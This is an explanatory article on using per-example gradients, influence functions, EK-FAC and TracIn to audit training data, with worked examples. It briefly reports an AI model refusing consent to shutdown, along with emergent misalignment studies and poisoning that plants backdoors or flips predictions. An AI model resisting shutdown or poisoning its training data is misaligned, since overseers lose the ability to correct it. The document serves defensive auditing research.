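# Auditing training data with per-example gradients

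## Per-example gradients and the questions an audit asks of them

An audit of training data tries to find which examples are responsible for something a machine learning model does, or should not have been in the training set at all. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) write a model's prediction as a function of the input and the model's parameters, and point out that the parameters are themselves a function of the whole training set. A bizarre answer may therefore be due entirely to a few defective training examples. An auditor can look for such examples by reading them, or by using gradients to examine how each one would change the model.

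The parameters, written θ, are the numbers that training adjusts; a large language model has billions of them. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example, and lower is better. For a language model an example is often a prompt with an answer. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, take the loss to be the mean cross-entropy over the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to each correct token. The per-example gradient g(z) is the derivative of the loss on one example z with respect to the parameters. It has one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. A training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

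θ′ = θ − η g(z)

where η is the step size. Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining takes such steps on an enormous body of text, with the task of predicting the next token. Fine-tuning continues on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developers want. A cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and many of the experiments on auditing use it because they have to train the same model again and again.

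### What ordinary training throws away

In practice, a training step rarely uses one example. *Per-example Gradients* (Roulet and Agarwala, 2025) describes the usual loop, which fetches a mini-batch of B examples, computes the gradient of their average loss, and passes it to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The optimiser uses only this average gradient, so the software returns nothing else. Keeping the separate gradients would take B times the memory of the model's parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, one gradient takes 14 gigabytes, and a batch of 16 would take 224.

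Each example is processed separately through the forward and backward passes, and information about individual examples is lost late in the computation, when their gradients are summed. *ZEMA* (2026), which describes an optimiser that relies on how much the gradients in a batch differ, identifies this sum as the point where that variation is lost. When a batch is split across several processors, a further sum across processors removes what remains of it.

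The layers of a network have a structure that makes the separate gradients easier to recover. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. For each token t, let a_t be the vector that enters the layer (the input activations) and d_t the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that leaves it. Changing the weight in row i and column j alters output i in proportion to input j, so the derivative for that weight is the product of entry i of d_t and entry j of a_t. Collecting these products gives a matrix, the outer product of the two vectors. The same weights act on every token, so the contributions add up:

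gradient of the loss with respect to W = Σ_t d_t a_tᵀ

If a single token has a = (1, 2) and d = (3, −1), the gradient has rows (3, 6) and (−1, −2). Its squared length is 50, which equals 5 × 10, the product of the squared lengths of a and d. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) used this identity to compute every example's gradient length from one ordinary backward pass, without building the gradients. The shortcut fails when an example has many tokens, because their outer products must be added before the length is measured.

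Even so, per-example gradients take less memory and time than their reputation suggests. Roulet and Agarwala found that training a 1.2-billion-parameter transformer, the standard architecture for language models, needed almost the same peak memory with per-example statistics as without them. In *Traceprop*, Nautiyal (2026) recorded compressed per-example gradients while fine-tuning a model with 1 billion parameters, which added 2.6% to the training time, or 11.3% with 6.9 billion. An auditor who starts from a finished model has to make another pass over the data to compute the gradients.

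### From one example's gradient to another example's loss

A gradient on z describes what a step on z does to the parameters. An audit usually needs to know what that step does to something else: a query z′, the output or behaviour whose causes the auditor is looking for. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, connect the two with a first-order Taylor expansion. For a small change in the parameters, the loss on the query changes by about the dot product of the query's gradient with that change. The change is −η g(z), so

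L(z′; θ) − L(z′; θ′) ≈ η g(z′) · g(z)

A step on z lowers the loss on the query by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. If the dot product is negative, the loss rises. *GRACE* (2026) uses the same expansion to choose reasoning examples and also gives the error term, which is of order η², so halving η roughly quarters the error.

A model with a single parameter θ illustrates all of this. The model is fit to the points 1, 2, 3 and 10, with the loss ½(θ − z)² for each point z. The best fit is the mean, θ = 4. The gradient on each point is θ − z, which gives 3, 2, 1 and −6. For a query value of 9, the gradient is −5 and the loss is 12.5. The table shows how one step of size 0.01 on each training point changes the query loss.

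| Training point | Gradient | Dot product with query gradient | Predicted change in query loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −15 | +0.150 | +0.150 |
| 2 | 2 | −10 | +0.100 | +0.100 |
| 3 | 1 | −5 | +0.050 | +0.050 |
| 10 | −6 | 30 | −0.300 | −0.298 |

The step on 10 moves θ to 4.06, closer to 9, and lowers the query loss by about 0.30. Steps on the other points move θ away from 9. The four gradients sum to zero, as they must at the best fit, so a step on the whole batch would leave θ unchanged. The average gradient doesn't show that the gradient for 10 is as large as the other three combined and opposite in sign.

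This estimated effect of a training example on a query is called its influence. Papers differ on the sign. Here, positive influence means that training on the example promotes the queried behaviour, so 10 has positive influence on the query 9 and the other points have negative influence. An example's self-influence is its influence on its own loss, which in first-order form is η times the squared length of its gradient.

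The approximation depends on small steps. With η = 1, a step on 10 would move θ to 10 and lower the query loss by 12, whereas the formula predicts a drop of 30, more than the entire loss. Real steps are small enough for the formula to work well, at least in a small network. Pruthi and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in loss at each step in a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters and found a correlation of 0.978. Their derivation assumes plain gradient descent, so optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step, need a modified formula. A good prediction for one step also does not establish what would have happened if the example had been missing from the start. That depends on the curvature of the loss, described by the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives.

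### Norm, dot product and cosine

An auditor can compute the norm, or length, of an example's gradient without choosing a query. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) shows that one example's contribution to the fall in loss on any other is at most a constant times its gradient norm. An example with a large norm could therefore have a large effect, but the norm does not identify which other examples it would affect.

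The dot product of two gradients is the product of their norms and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the gradients' directions. The gradients (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1, although the second is twice as long. The gradients (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0, so a small step on either example leaves the loss on the other almost unchanged. In the four-point fit, the gradients have only one dimension, so every cosine is 1 or −1.

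*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) lists both measures, under the names Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos, among the first-order methods that need only the finished model. The dot product follows from the Taylor expansion, but *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023) points out that a few examples with abnormally large gradients can rank near the top for every query. Cosine avoids this problem by ignoring gradient size. Kim and colleagues say that LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, uses cosine for this reason, because differences in norm would otherwise make an example's rank depend on the length of its answer. But cosine also gives a high rank to an example whose gradient is perfectly aligned with the query's but so small that training on it would hardly change the model, so neither measure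 is right for every audit.

For one linear layer, each example's gradient is a sum of outer products over its tokens, so the dot product of two examples' gradients is the sum of (a · a′)(d · d′) over all pairs of tokens, one from each example. Here a is the layer's input at a token, and d is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that token. A pair contributes strongly to the score when both the inputs and the output gradients are similar, whether or not the tokens are similar in meaning.

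### Three audit questions

The most familiar question is which training examples caused a known behaviour. Estimating each example's contribution is called training data attribution. A typical case is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) recalls the original finding, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to advocate harm to humans. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad advice, collected the models' answers to unrelated questions, and had another model grade how misaligned each answer was. They then turned the graded answers into a single gradient to use as their query. This method requires a model that is already misaligned.

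Attribution can also estimate how an example would affect a model if it were used in training. This requires a target and an existing model, but not the finished one. Pruthi and colleagues note that their score can be interpreted as the effect an example would have had if training had visited it, so it also applies to examples outside the training set. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) scores candidate documents by how closely their gradients in a reference model align with those of a target set, focusing on data that degrades a model's safety. These estimates can differ from attributions for past training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) notes that in pretraining, the data that most shaped a model so far is not necessarily the best data for training it further.

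An auditor may also have no particular behaviour in mind and want to know which examples are anomalous. Some will be mistakes, such as wrong labels. Others may be poisoned, planted or altered by someone to make the model misbehave. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and ordinary testing will miss it if nobody tries the trigger. Without a known behaviour, the auditor cannot write a query and has to rely on gradient norms or look for gradients that point away from the rest.

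An auditor can search for anomalies before training, but each gradient is computed at particular parameter values, and the ranking of examples can change with those values. At θ = 0 the four points have gradients −1, −2, −3 and −10, so the point 1 looks the most ordinary. At the fitted θ = 4, its gradient is the second largest in magnitude, after that of the point 10. Pruthi and colleagues searched for mislabelled images using saved copies of a model that had already trained on the wrong labels, so their success does not show that the same search would have worked before training.

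The remaining question is whether a given example was in the training data at all, which researchers call membership inference. It matters for privacy and for detecting benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, which inflates a model's score. Answering it always requires the trained model, because it concerns that model's history. Tests based on gradient size usually look for smaller gradients on training examples, so they can reveal membership only where a model fits those examples more closely than similar ones it was not trained on. Such a test would fail on the four-point fit, where the value 4 has a gradient of exactly zero but was never in the data, while 10 was in the data and has the largest gradient.

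### Measuring whether an audit worked

When an experimenter has planted the bad examples, the natural measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted example scores above a randomly chosen other example. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gives 1. If two planted examples score 5 and 2 and two others score 3 and 1, the planted example scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75.

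*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) stresses that this probability keeps its meaning however rare the targets are. A human reviewer's workload, however, does depend on how rare they are. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives a simulation with rare targets in which the AUC is 0.95 but average precision, which reflects how many of the flagged cases are real, is only 0.32. If 100 of 100,000 training examples are poisoned, and a cut-off catches 90% of them while flagging 5% of the clean ones, the reviewer receives 90 poisoned examples and 4,995 clean ones.

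AUC is also a limited measure when an audit is meant to find causes, because it only compares scores with labels, and a label such as "harmful" does not establish that the example affected the model. Paulo and colleagues trained a model on an equal mixture of good and bad advice. A safety classifier, WildGuard, picked out the bad advice with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for a gradient method called EK-FAC. Yet removing data by the EK-FAC scores changed the model's misalignment at least as much as removing it by the WildGuard scores.

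That comparison relies on the retraining test, in which researchers remove the examples that a method ranks highest, train again, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of random examples. In the main experiment of Paulo and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. They repeated each condition with 12 combinations of random seed and data order so that the outcome would not depend on chance in a single run.

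Filtering by score should be compared with removing the same amount of data at random, because random removal can also reduce the behaviour. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and the resulting model was misaligned in 18.72% of its answers. Removing half the mixture by EK-FAC score lowered the rate to 12.15%, but removing a random half lowered it to 13.94%. In a larger experiment, they ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents for each of seven everyday behaviours, such as bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid, and removed the top 10% or 25%. No method clearly beat random removal for most of the behaviours; the exception was refusal of harmful requests.

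A failed retraining test is harder to interpret than a successful one. The ranking may be wrong, or the remaining examples may be enough to teach the same thing. Epifano's results make the second explanation a serious possibility. Deleting a quarter of the bad medical advice from a training mixture lowered the misalignment rate only from 28.5% to 26.8%, a difference that was not distinguishable from zero with three training runs. Replacing the same rows with correct answers lowered it to 19.5%, so changing those rows could affect the model even though deleting them had little effect. Retraining tests are also limited by compute. Nautiyal could do the hundreds of retraining runs needed for a related quality measure only on a small transformer, and had to leave the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters out of that comparison.

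## How influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example

An auditor could measure the effect of one training example by deleting it, training the model again and comparing the two models. Doing this for every example in a set of a million would take a million training runs. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from a single trained model, using gradients and the curvature of the loss. Hampel (1974) introduced the technique in robust statistics, where most early work used small datasets; Koh and Liang (2017) mention one with 24 data points and 10 parameters. Their paper, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique into deep learning.

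### The derivation

Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over n examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z; θ) instead. The minimum moves to a new position θ(ε). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε g(z; θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term gives the Hessian H of the average loss, multiplied by the rate at which the minimum moves. The second gives g(z), since the rest of its derivative contains a factor of ε and vanishes. Hence

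H dθ/dε + g(z) = 0, or dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g(z)

Each training example has weight 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. If the minimum moves roughly in proportion to ε over that range, removal shifts the parameters by about (1/n) H⁻¹ g(z). Taking the product with the query's gradient gives the effect on the query:

change in L(z′) when z is absent ≈ (1/n) g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

A positive value means removing z would raise the query loss, so z has positive influence. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front because they measure how the loss changes when z gains weight.

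The influence function differs from the dot product for a single training step only in placing the inverse Hessian between the two gradients. The inverse Hessian shrinks an example's effect along directions in which the loss curves steeply and enlarges it along flat ones. For example, a model might have two parameters, with curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and a query gradient of (1, 1). By dot product, an example with gradient (2, 0) scores 2 and one with gradient (0, 1) scores 1. With the inverse Hessian, the scores are 0.02 and 1. Koh and Liang describe this as resistance from the other training points. Moving along a steep direction would raise the loss on those points, so the minimum can't move far that way.

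In the four-point fit from the previous section, the Hessian of the average loss is 1 and the best fit is θ = 4. The table compares the formula's estimates with the results of refitting for the query value 9.

| Removed point | Predicted θ | Actual θ | Predicted change in query loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5.00 | −3.75 | −4.50 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.67 | −2.50 | −3.11 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 | −1.25 | −1.61 |
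| 10 | 2.50 | 2.00 | +7.50 | +12.00 |

The formula ranks the points correctly but underestimates every effect, because a quarter of the data is a large amount to remove. Removing the point 10 also removes its share of the loss's curvature, which the formula ignores, so the true shift is 4/3 of the predicted one. A second error arises because the query loss is a parabola and the formula approximates it by its tangent. For a shift of −2, the loss rises by 10 along the tangent and 12 along the curve. The first error shrinks as the dataset grows. With 1,000 points, the true shift would be 1000/999 of the prediction.

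### Koh and Liang's experiments

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has 10¹² entries, so inverting it is infeasible. Koh and Liang avoid building it by using an algorithm called LiSSA, which approximates H⁻¹v by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as one gradient. LiSSA starts with r = v and repeatedly replaces r with v + (I − H)r. If H were the single number 0.5 and v were 1, r would go through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 on its way to 2, which is 1/0.5. An auditor runs LiSSA once, with the query's gradient as v, then takes the dot product of the result with each training gradient.

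Koh and Liang first tested the formula on logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum, using 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For a misclassified test digit, they removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn and retrained the model. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. They then tested a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 for the 100 most influential images, although they retrained this network by continuing from the trained parameters for another 30,000 steps instead of starting over.

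They also ran a small audit of an error they had caused on purpose. From a dataset of 20,000 diabetic patients, they removed 20 of the 24 children, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. A logistic regression model trained on this data misclassified many children in the test set. Inspecting the model's coefficients didn't reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But for a misclassified child, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

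In another experiment, Koh and Liang used a related formula to find changes to a training image that would raise the loss on a chosen test image. The model was trained on 1,800 images to distinguish dogs from fish. Targeting each test image separately, they flipped the prediction on 335 of the 591 that the model had classified correctly by making an invisible change to one training image. They trained only the top layer of the network, which makes the problem equivalent to logistic regression and so close to the conditions that the derivation requires. They also used self-influence to find mislabelled spam emails.

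### What fails in neural networks

The derivation requires a single minimum, upward curvature in every direction around it, and parameters that have reached it. Neural networks usually meet none of these conditions. Suppose the four-point model had two parameters and predicted their sum. Every pair that adds up to 4 would fit equally well, so the curvature along that line of solutions would be zero and the Hessian would have no inverse. Refitting could end at a different pair depending on where it started. At parameters that are not a minimum, the curvature can be negative in some directions, and dividing by it reverses the sign of the estimate in those directions. If training stopped early, the average gradient is not zero, so the derivation's first equation is false.

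The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing H⁻¹ with (H + λI)⁻¹. The inverse then exists if λ is larger than the magnitude of any negative curvature, but damping also changes the estimate. In the four-point fit, λ = 0.5 would shrink the predicted shift for removing 10 from −1.5 to −1.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how much these violations matter in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They began with a tiny network trained on the Iris flower dataset, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that increases the loss's upward curvature, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making it deeper also lowered the correlation. Because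 the Hessian was exact, approximate inversion cannot explain these failures.

On handwritten digits, the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in a small convolutional network and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. In the small network, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and they fell sharply when Basu and colleagues evaluated training images of low influence instead of the top-ranked ones. The estimates are therefore more useful to an auditor who needs only the top of the ranking.

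On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 between the estimates and the retraining results for both of the test images they tried. But the retraining results were themselves unreliable. When they continued training on all of the data for two more passes, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, a change large enough to hide the effect of removing a single image. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the estimates.

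### The quantity that damped influence functions approximate

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. The first is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters. The second comes from damping, which keeps the new parameters close to the old ones, and the third from stopping training before it converges. The last two are true approximation errors, which come from treating the response to a removal as linear and from inverting the matrix inexactly. The first three parts dominated in every type of neural network that Bae and colleagues tested.

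Suppose training in the four-point fit had stopped early, at θ = 3. Removing the point 10 and training to convergence would give θ = 2, a shift of −1. That shift is the sum of +1 from finishing the training and −2 from removing the point, which is the only part that interests an auditor.

Bae and colleagues therefore defined a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped and f(θ, x) the model's output on input x. The PBRF for removing z is the set of parameters that minimises

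(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. D is the Bregman divergence, the loss at the new output minus its linear approximation from the old output. For the squared loss ½(y − t)², it is half the squared distance between the two outputs. The second term pushes the loss on z up, as removal would. The third term, damping, penalises changes to the parameters. Before the removal, θˢ minimises this objective exactly, even if training never converged. With θˢ = 3 and no damping, the PBRF for removing 10 is θ = 0.67, and the influence formula gives 1.25. Both values describe a local response to the removal, without the effect of further training.

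Bae and colleagues compared the targets by training several networks on handwritten digits and removing 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and each version of the true change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
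| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining without z, and so are not fragile. The table supports this, although removing random examples is a harsh test for the first two columns, because most single examples have effects so small that chance can hide them. The conclusion is less reassuring for an audit than for the theory. The PBRF describes how a trained model would respond to being nudged away from fitting z while keeping its other predictions nearly fixed. An auditor may instead want to know whether a model trained without certain data would have been harmless, and a high correlation with the PBRF doesn't show that influence functions can predict this. Bae and colleagues also found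 that the linear approximation gets much worse as more examples are removed.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

LiSSA can need thousands of iterations per query, which is too slow for large language models. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) presents an alternative that keeps only the few directions with the largest curvature. This made influence functions feasible for models with 300 million parameters. The method discards the flat directions, where the inverse Hessian is largest, on the grounds that estimates there are mostly noise.

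*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled influence functions to a model with 52 billion parameters using an approximation called EK-FAC. Later studies of emergent misalignment used the same method to rank training examples. EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has negative curvature. For a language model, this matrix is the average outer product of a gradient with itself, provided the gradients are computed on tokens sampled from the model's predictions rather than the real next tokens.

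A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the matrix alone has 10¹² entries. K-FAC, the simpler method on which EK-FAC builds, makes this manageable with two assumptions. It treats different layers as independent, so that each layer has its own separate block. Within a layer, each token's gradient is the outer product d aᵀ described in the previous section. K-FAC treats the layer's input a and the output gradient d as statistically independent, so it can average them separately:

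A = average of a aᵀ, S = average of d dᵀ

Each of these matrices has only a million entries. If V is the query's gradient for the layer, arranged as a matrix, then applying the inverse curvature to it takes two matrix products, S⁻¹ V A⁻¹.

The independence assumption forces the curvature in each direction to be the product of one number from A and one from S. If the curvatures of A were 1 and 4 and those of S were 1 and 9, the layer's four curvatures would have to be 1, 4, 9 and 36. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one by averaging the squared length of actual gradients' components in that direction. Damping then only requires adding λ to each measured value. The correction also helps in transformers, where a weight's gradient is a sum over many tokens. EK-FAC measures curvature from the whole sum, whereas A and S treat the tokens as unrelated.

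Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which contain most of a transformer's parameters, and left out attention. In a test on a much smaller language model, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that leaving out attention lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. In the same test, the method of Schioppa and colleagues gave poor estimates and needed about 120 times as much computation as EK-FAC for each pair of examples.

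### Influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

Retraining large models was impractical, so Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC's estimates with the PBRF instead. On small image and regression models and on a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster when there were several queries. Both methods were more accurate than the plain dot product of gradients. On the language model, the sequences that the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable relationship to the query, whereas those that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with it.

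Computing the training gradients then took the most compute, since searching the whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. For some queries, Grosse and colleagues first selected 10,000 sequences that shared distinctive words with the query. This filter takes little compute, but it misses any influential text that is worded differently. For the other queries, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences and reused each training gradient across many queries.

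They found that influence was concentrated in a small share of the training sequences, but not in just a handful. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. An influence of 1 means that adding one copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In the eight queries they plotted for the largest model, no sequence had an influence that high, and values above 0.1 were rare. Deleting the single most influential document would therefore hardly change the probability of such an answer.

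As models grew, the connection between a query and its most influential texts became more abstract. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For the model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the query, such as "continue existing" in a news report about a coalition government, but had little to do with its meaning. For the model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which the crew of a spaceship prepares to leave the computer Hal behind, and the next was about a man trying to survive in a desert. Grosse and colleagues saw a similar change in queries about programming and mathematics. Texts in other languages also had more influence on larger models.

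Word order was a surprising exception. A training sequence had substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer, and reversing them brought the influence close to zero. For a prompt about the first US president, a text that names George Washington only before it mentions the presidency would have almost no influence. This could be a real limit on what models learn from a text or a fault in the estimate, and we can't tell which from influence scores alone. The shutdown answer also came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the influence scores describe smaller pretrained models. The scores are therefore better evidence of how such an answer became possible than of why the assistant gave it.

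### How far accurate curvature pays

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) found that, in a controlled classification task, better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. This result was not guaranteed, because the other assumptions behind influence functions fail even with an exact Hessian. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) argues from theory that EK-FAC should have a smaller error than LiSSA in large models. The proof assumes that EK-FAC has the right directions and can be wrong only about the curvature along them. It therefore omits the error from treating a and d as independent, which is the main reason to doubt EK-FAC.

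In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a test on language models in which the cause was known. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical construction. For test items that only the model trained on those sentences got right, they checked whether the sentences appeared among the ten most influential. K-FAC did best of three gradient methods on all four constructions, and a version with no curvature correction was consistently the weakest. EK-FAC did not clearly improve on K-FAC, so they left it out of the main experiments.

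The size of the gain depended on the construction. At best, 86% of the top ten had the right construction for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". BM25, a keyword search that uses no gradients, scored 100% on reflexives. For facts about the world, no method exceeded 35%. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the test item, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself", so a low score partly reflects a narrow definition of relevance. Still, some correction for curvature seems worth the extra computation, but the evidence for refining the correction further comes mainly from small classifiers.

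### When retraining gives a different answer each time

All of these methods start from one trained model, but training the same network twice on the same data can produce models that behave differently. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small digit classifier twice, changing only the order of two images of the same class. One image received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions and two other methods also selected noticeably different sets of influential examples from one random seed to the next.

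Averaging over runs doesn't fully solve the problem, because two examples with the same average effect can affect individual runs differently. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the rest. A developer who will train once should remove the first, but one who will train many times and keep the best model gains more from removing the second.

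Their alternative treats influence as a hypothesis test, measuring how easily someone could tell from the outcome of a training run whether the example had been in the data. They express this as a number μ, the distance between two bell curves of standard deviation 1, one for runs with the example and one for runs without it. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would detect the removal in about 26% of runs if μ = 1, and in 91% if μ = 3. Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, but f-INE approximates it in one by comparing the query's gradient at each step with the gradients of batches with and without the example. Panda and colleagues used it to find poisoned examples that steered the opinions of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The method needs the model's parameters at every training step, so an auditor who receives only a finished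 model can't use it.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) also takes the whole distribution of training runs as its target. This makes it possible to identify examples that make a model's behaviour more or less variable without changing its average. The paper also shows that influence functions are a limiting case of differentiating through the steps of training, without assuming that the loss is convex. This justifies the formula for neural networks, which the classical derivation cannot do, but the result applies to many possible runs and not to the one that produced a particular model.

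Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting the Hessian. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) use noisy gradient steps to sample many parameter settings around the trained ones. They then estimate influence from how the losses vary across the samples. If the loss on a training example and the loss on the query tend to rise and fall together, the example has positive influence. In the four-point fit, sampling θ from a bell curve around 4 with variance σ² gives a covariance of 30σ² + σ⁴/2 between the losses on the point 10 and the query 9. For small σ, this is close to 30σ², where 30 is the product of the two gradients, as in the classical formula. The second term comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the classical formula omits. With several parameters, the samples spread further along flat directions than steep ones,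 and this spread takes the place of the inverse Hessian. Kreer and colleagues applied the method to networks with billions of parameters and report state-of-the-art accuracy in predicting the results of retraining.

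## TracIn and other methods that follow the course of training

An influence function uses only the finished model, so it cannot account for when an example appeared in training or how well trained the model was at that point. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced, instead tracks the loss on the query during training and credits each example with the changes in that loss at the steps that used the example.

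### From training steps to checkpoints

Suppose training uses one example at a time, and step t moves the parameters from θ_t to θ_{t+1}. The ideal influence of z on the query z′ is

Σ [L(z′; θ_t) − L(z′; θ_{t+1})], summed over the steps t that used z

Every step belongs to one example, so the influences of all the examples add up to the total fall in the query loss. To compute them directly, an auditor would have to choose the query before training began. TracIn therefore replaces each change in loss with its first-order estimate, η_t g(z; θ_t) · g(z′; θ_t). This still requires the parameters at every step, which developers rarely keep. The practical version uses k saved checkpoints:

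influence of z on z′ ≈ Σᵢ ηᵢ g(z; θᵢ) · g(z′; θᵢ), for i = 1 to k

Here θᵢ is the i-th checkpoint and ηᵢ is the step size in the stretch of training that led up to it.

As an example, suppose the four-point model from the earlier sections starts at θ = 0 and makes two passes through the data, taking a step of size 0.1 on each of the points 1, 2, 3 and 10 in that order. A checkpoint is saved after each pass, with θ = 1.505 at the first and θ = 2.492 at the second. At the first checkpoint, the gradient is −7.495 on the query 9 and −8.495 on the point 10, so the point 10 scores 0.1 × 63.67 = 6.37. The table gives rounded scores for all four points and the true fall in query loss over the two steps that used each one.

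| Training point | Score at first checkpoint | Score at second checkpoint | TracIn total | True fall in query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.97 | −1.35 | +0.52 |
| 2 | +0.37 | −0.32 | +0.05 | +2.08 |
| 3 | +1.12 | +0.33 | +1.45 | +3.43 |
| 10 | +6.37 | +4.89 | +11.25 | +13.30 |

TracIn ranks the points correctly but gives point 1 the wrong sign. The first step on that point moved θ from 0 to 0.1, closer to 9, and lowered the query loss by about 0.9. By the first checkpoint θ had passed 1, so neither checkpoint reflects that step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

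The choice of checkpoints therefore matters. Pruthi and colleagues recommend taking them from periods when the loss is falling steadily. Late checkpoints add little because the gradients are tiny by then, and scores from the final model alone can be noisy. In their digit classifier, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint did. Different checkpoints can also give high scores to different examples. When they used TracIn self-influence to find mislabelled images, an early checkpoint turned up more deer and frogs, and a later one more trucks.

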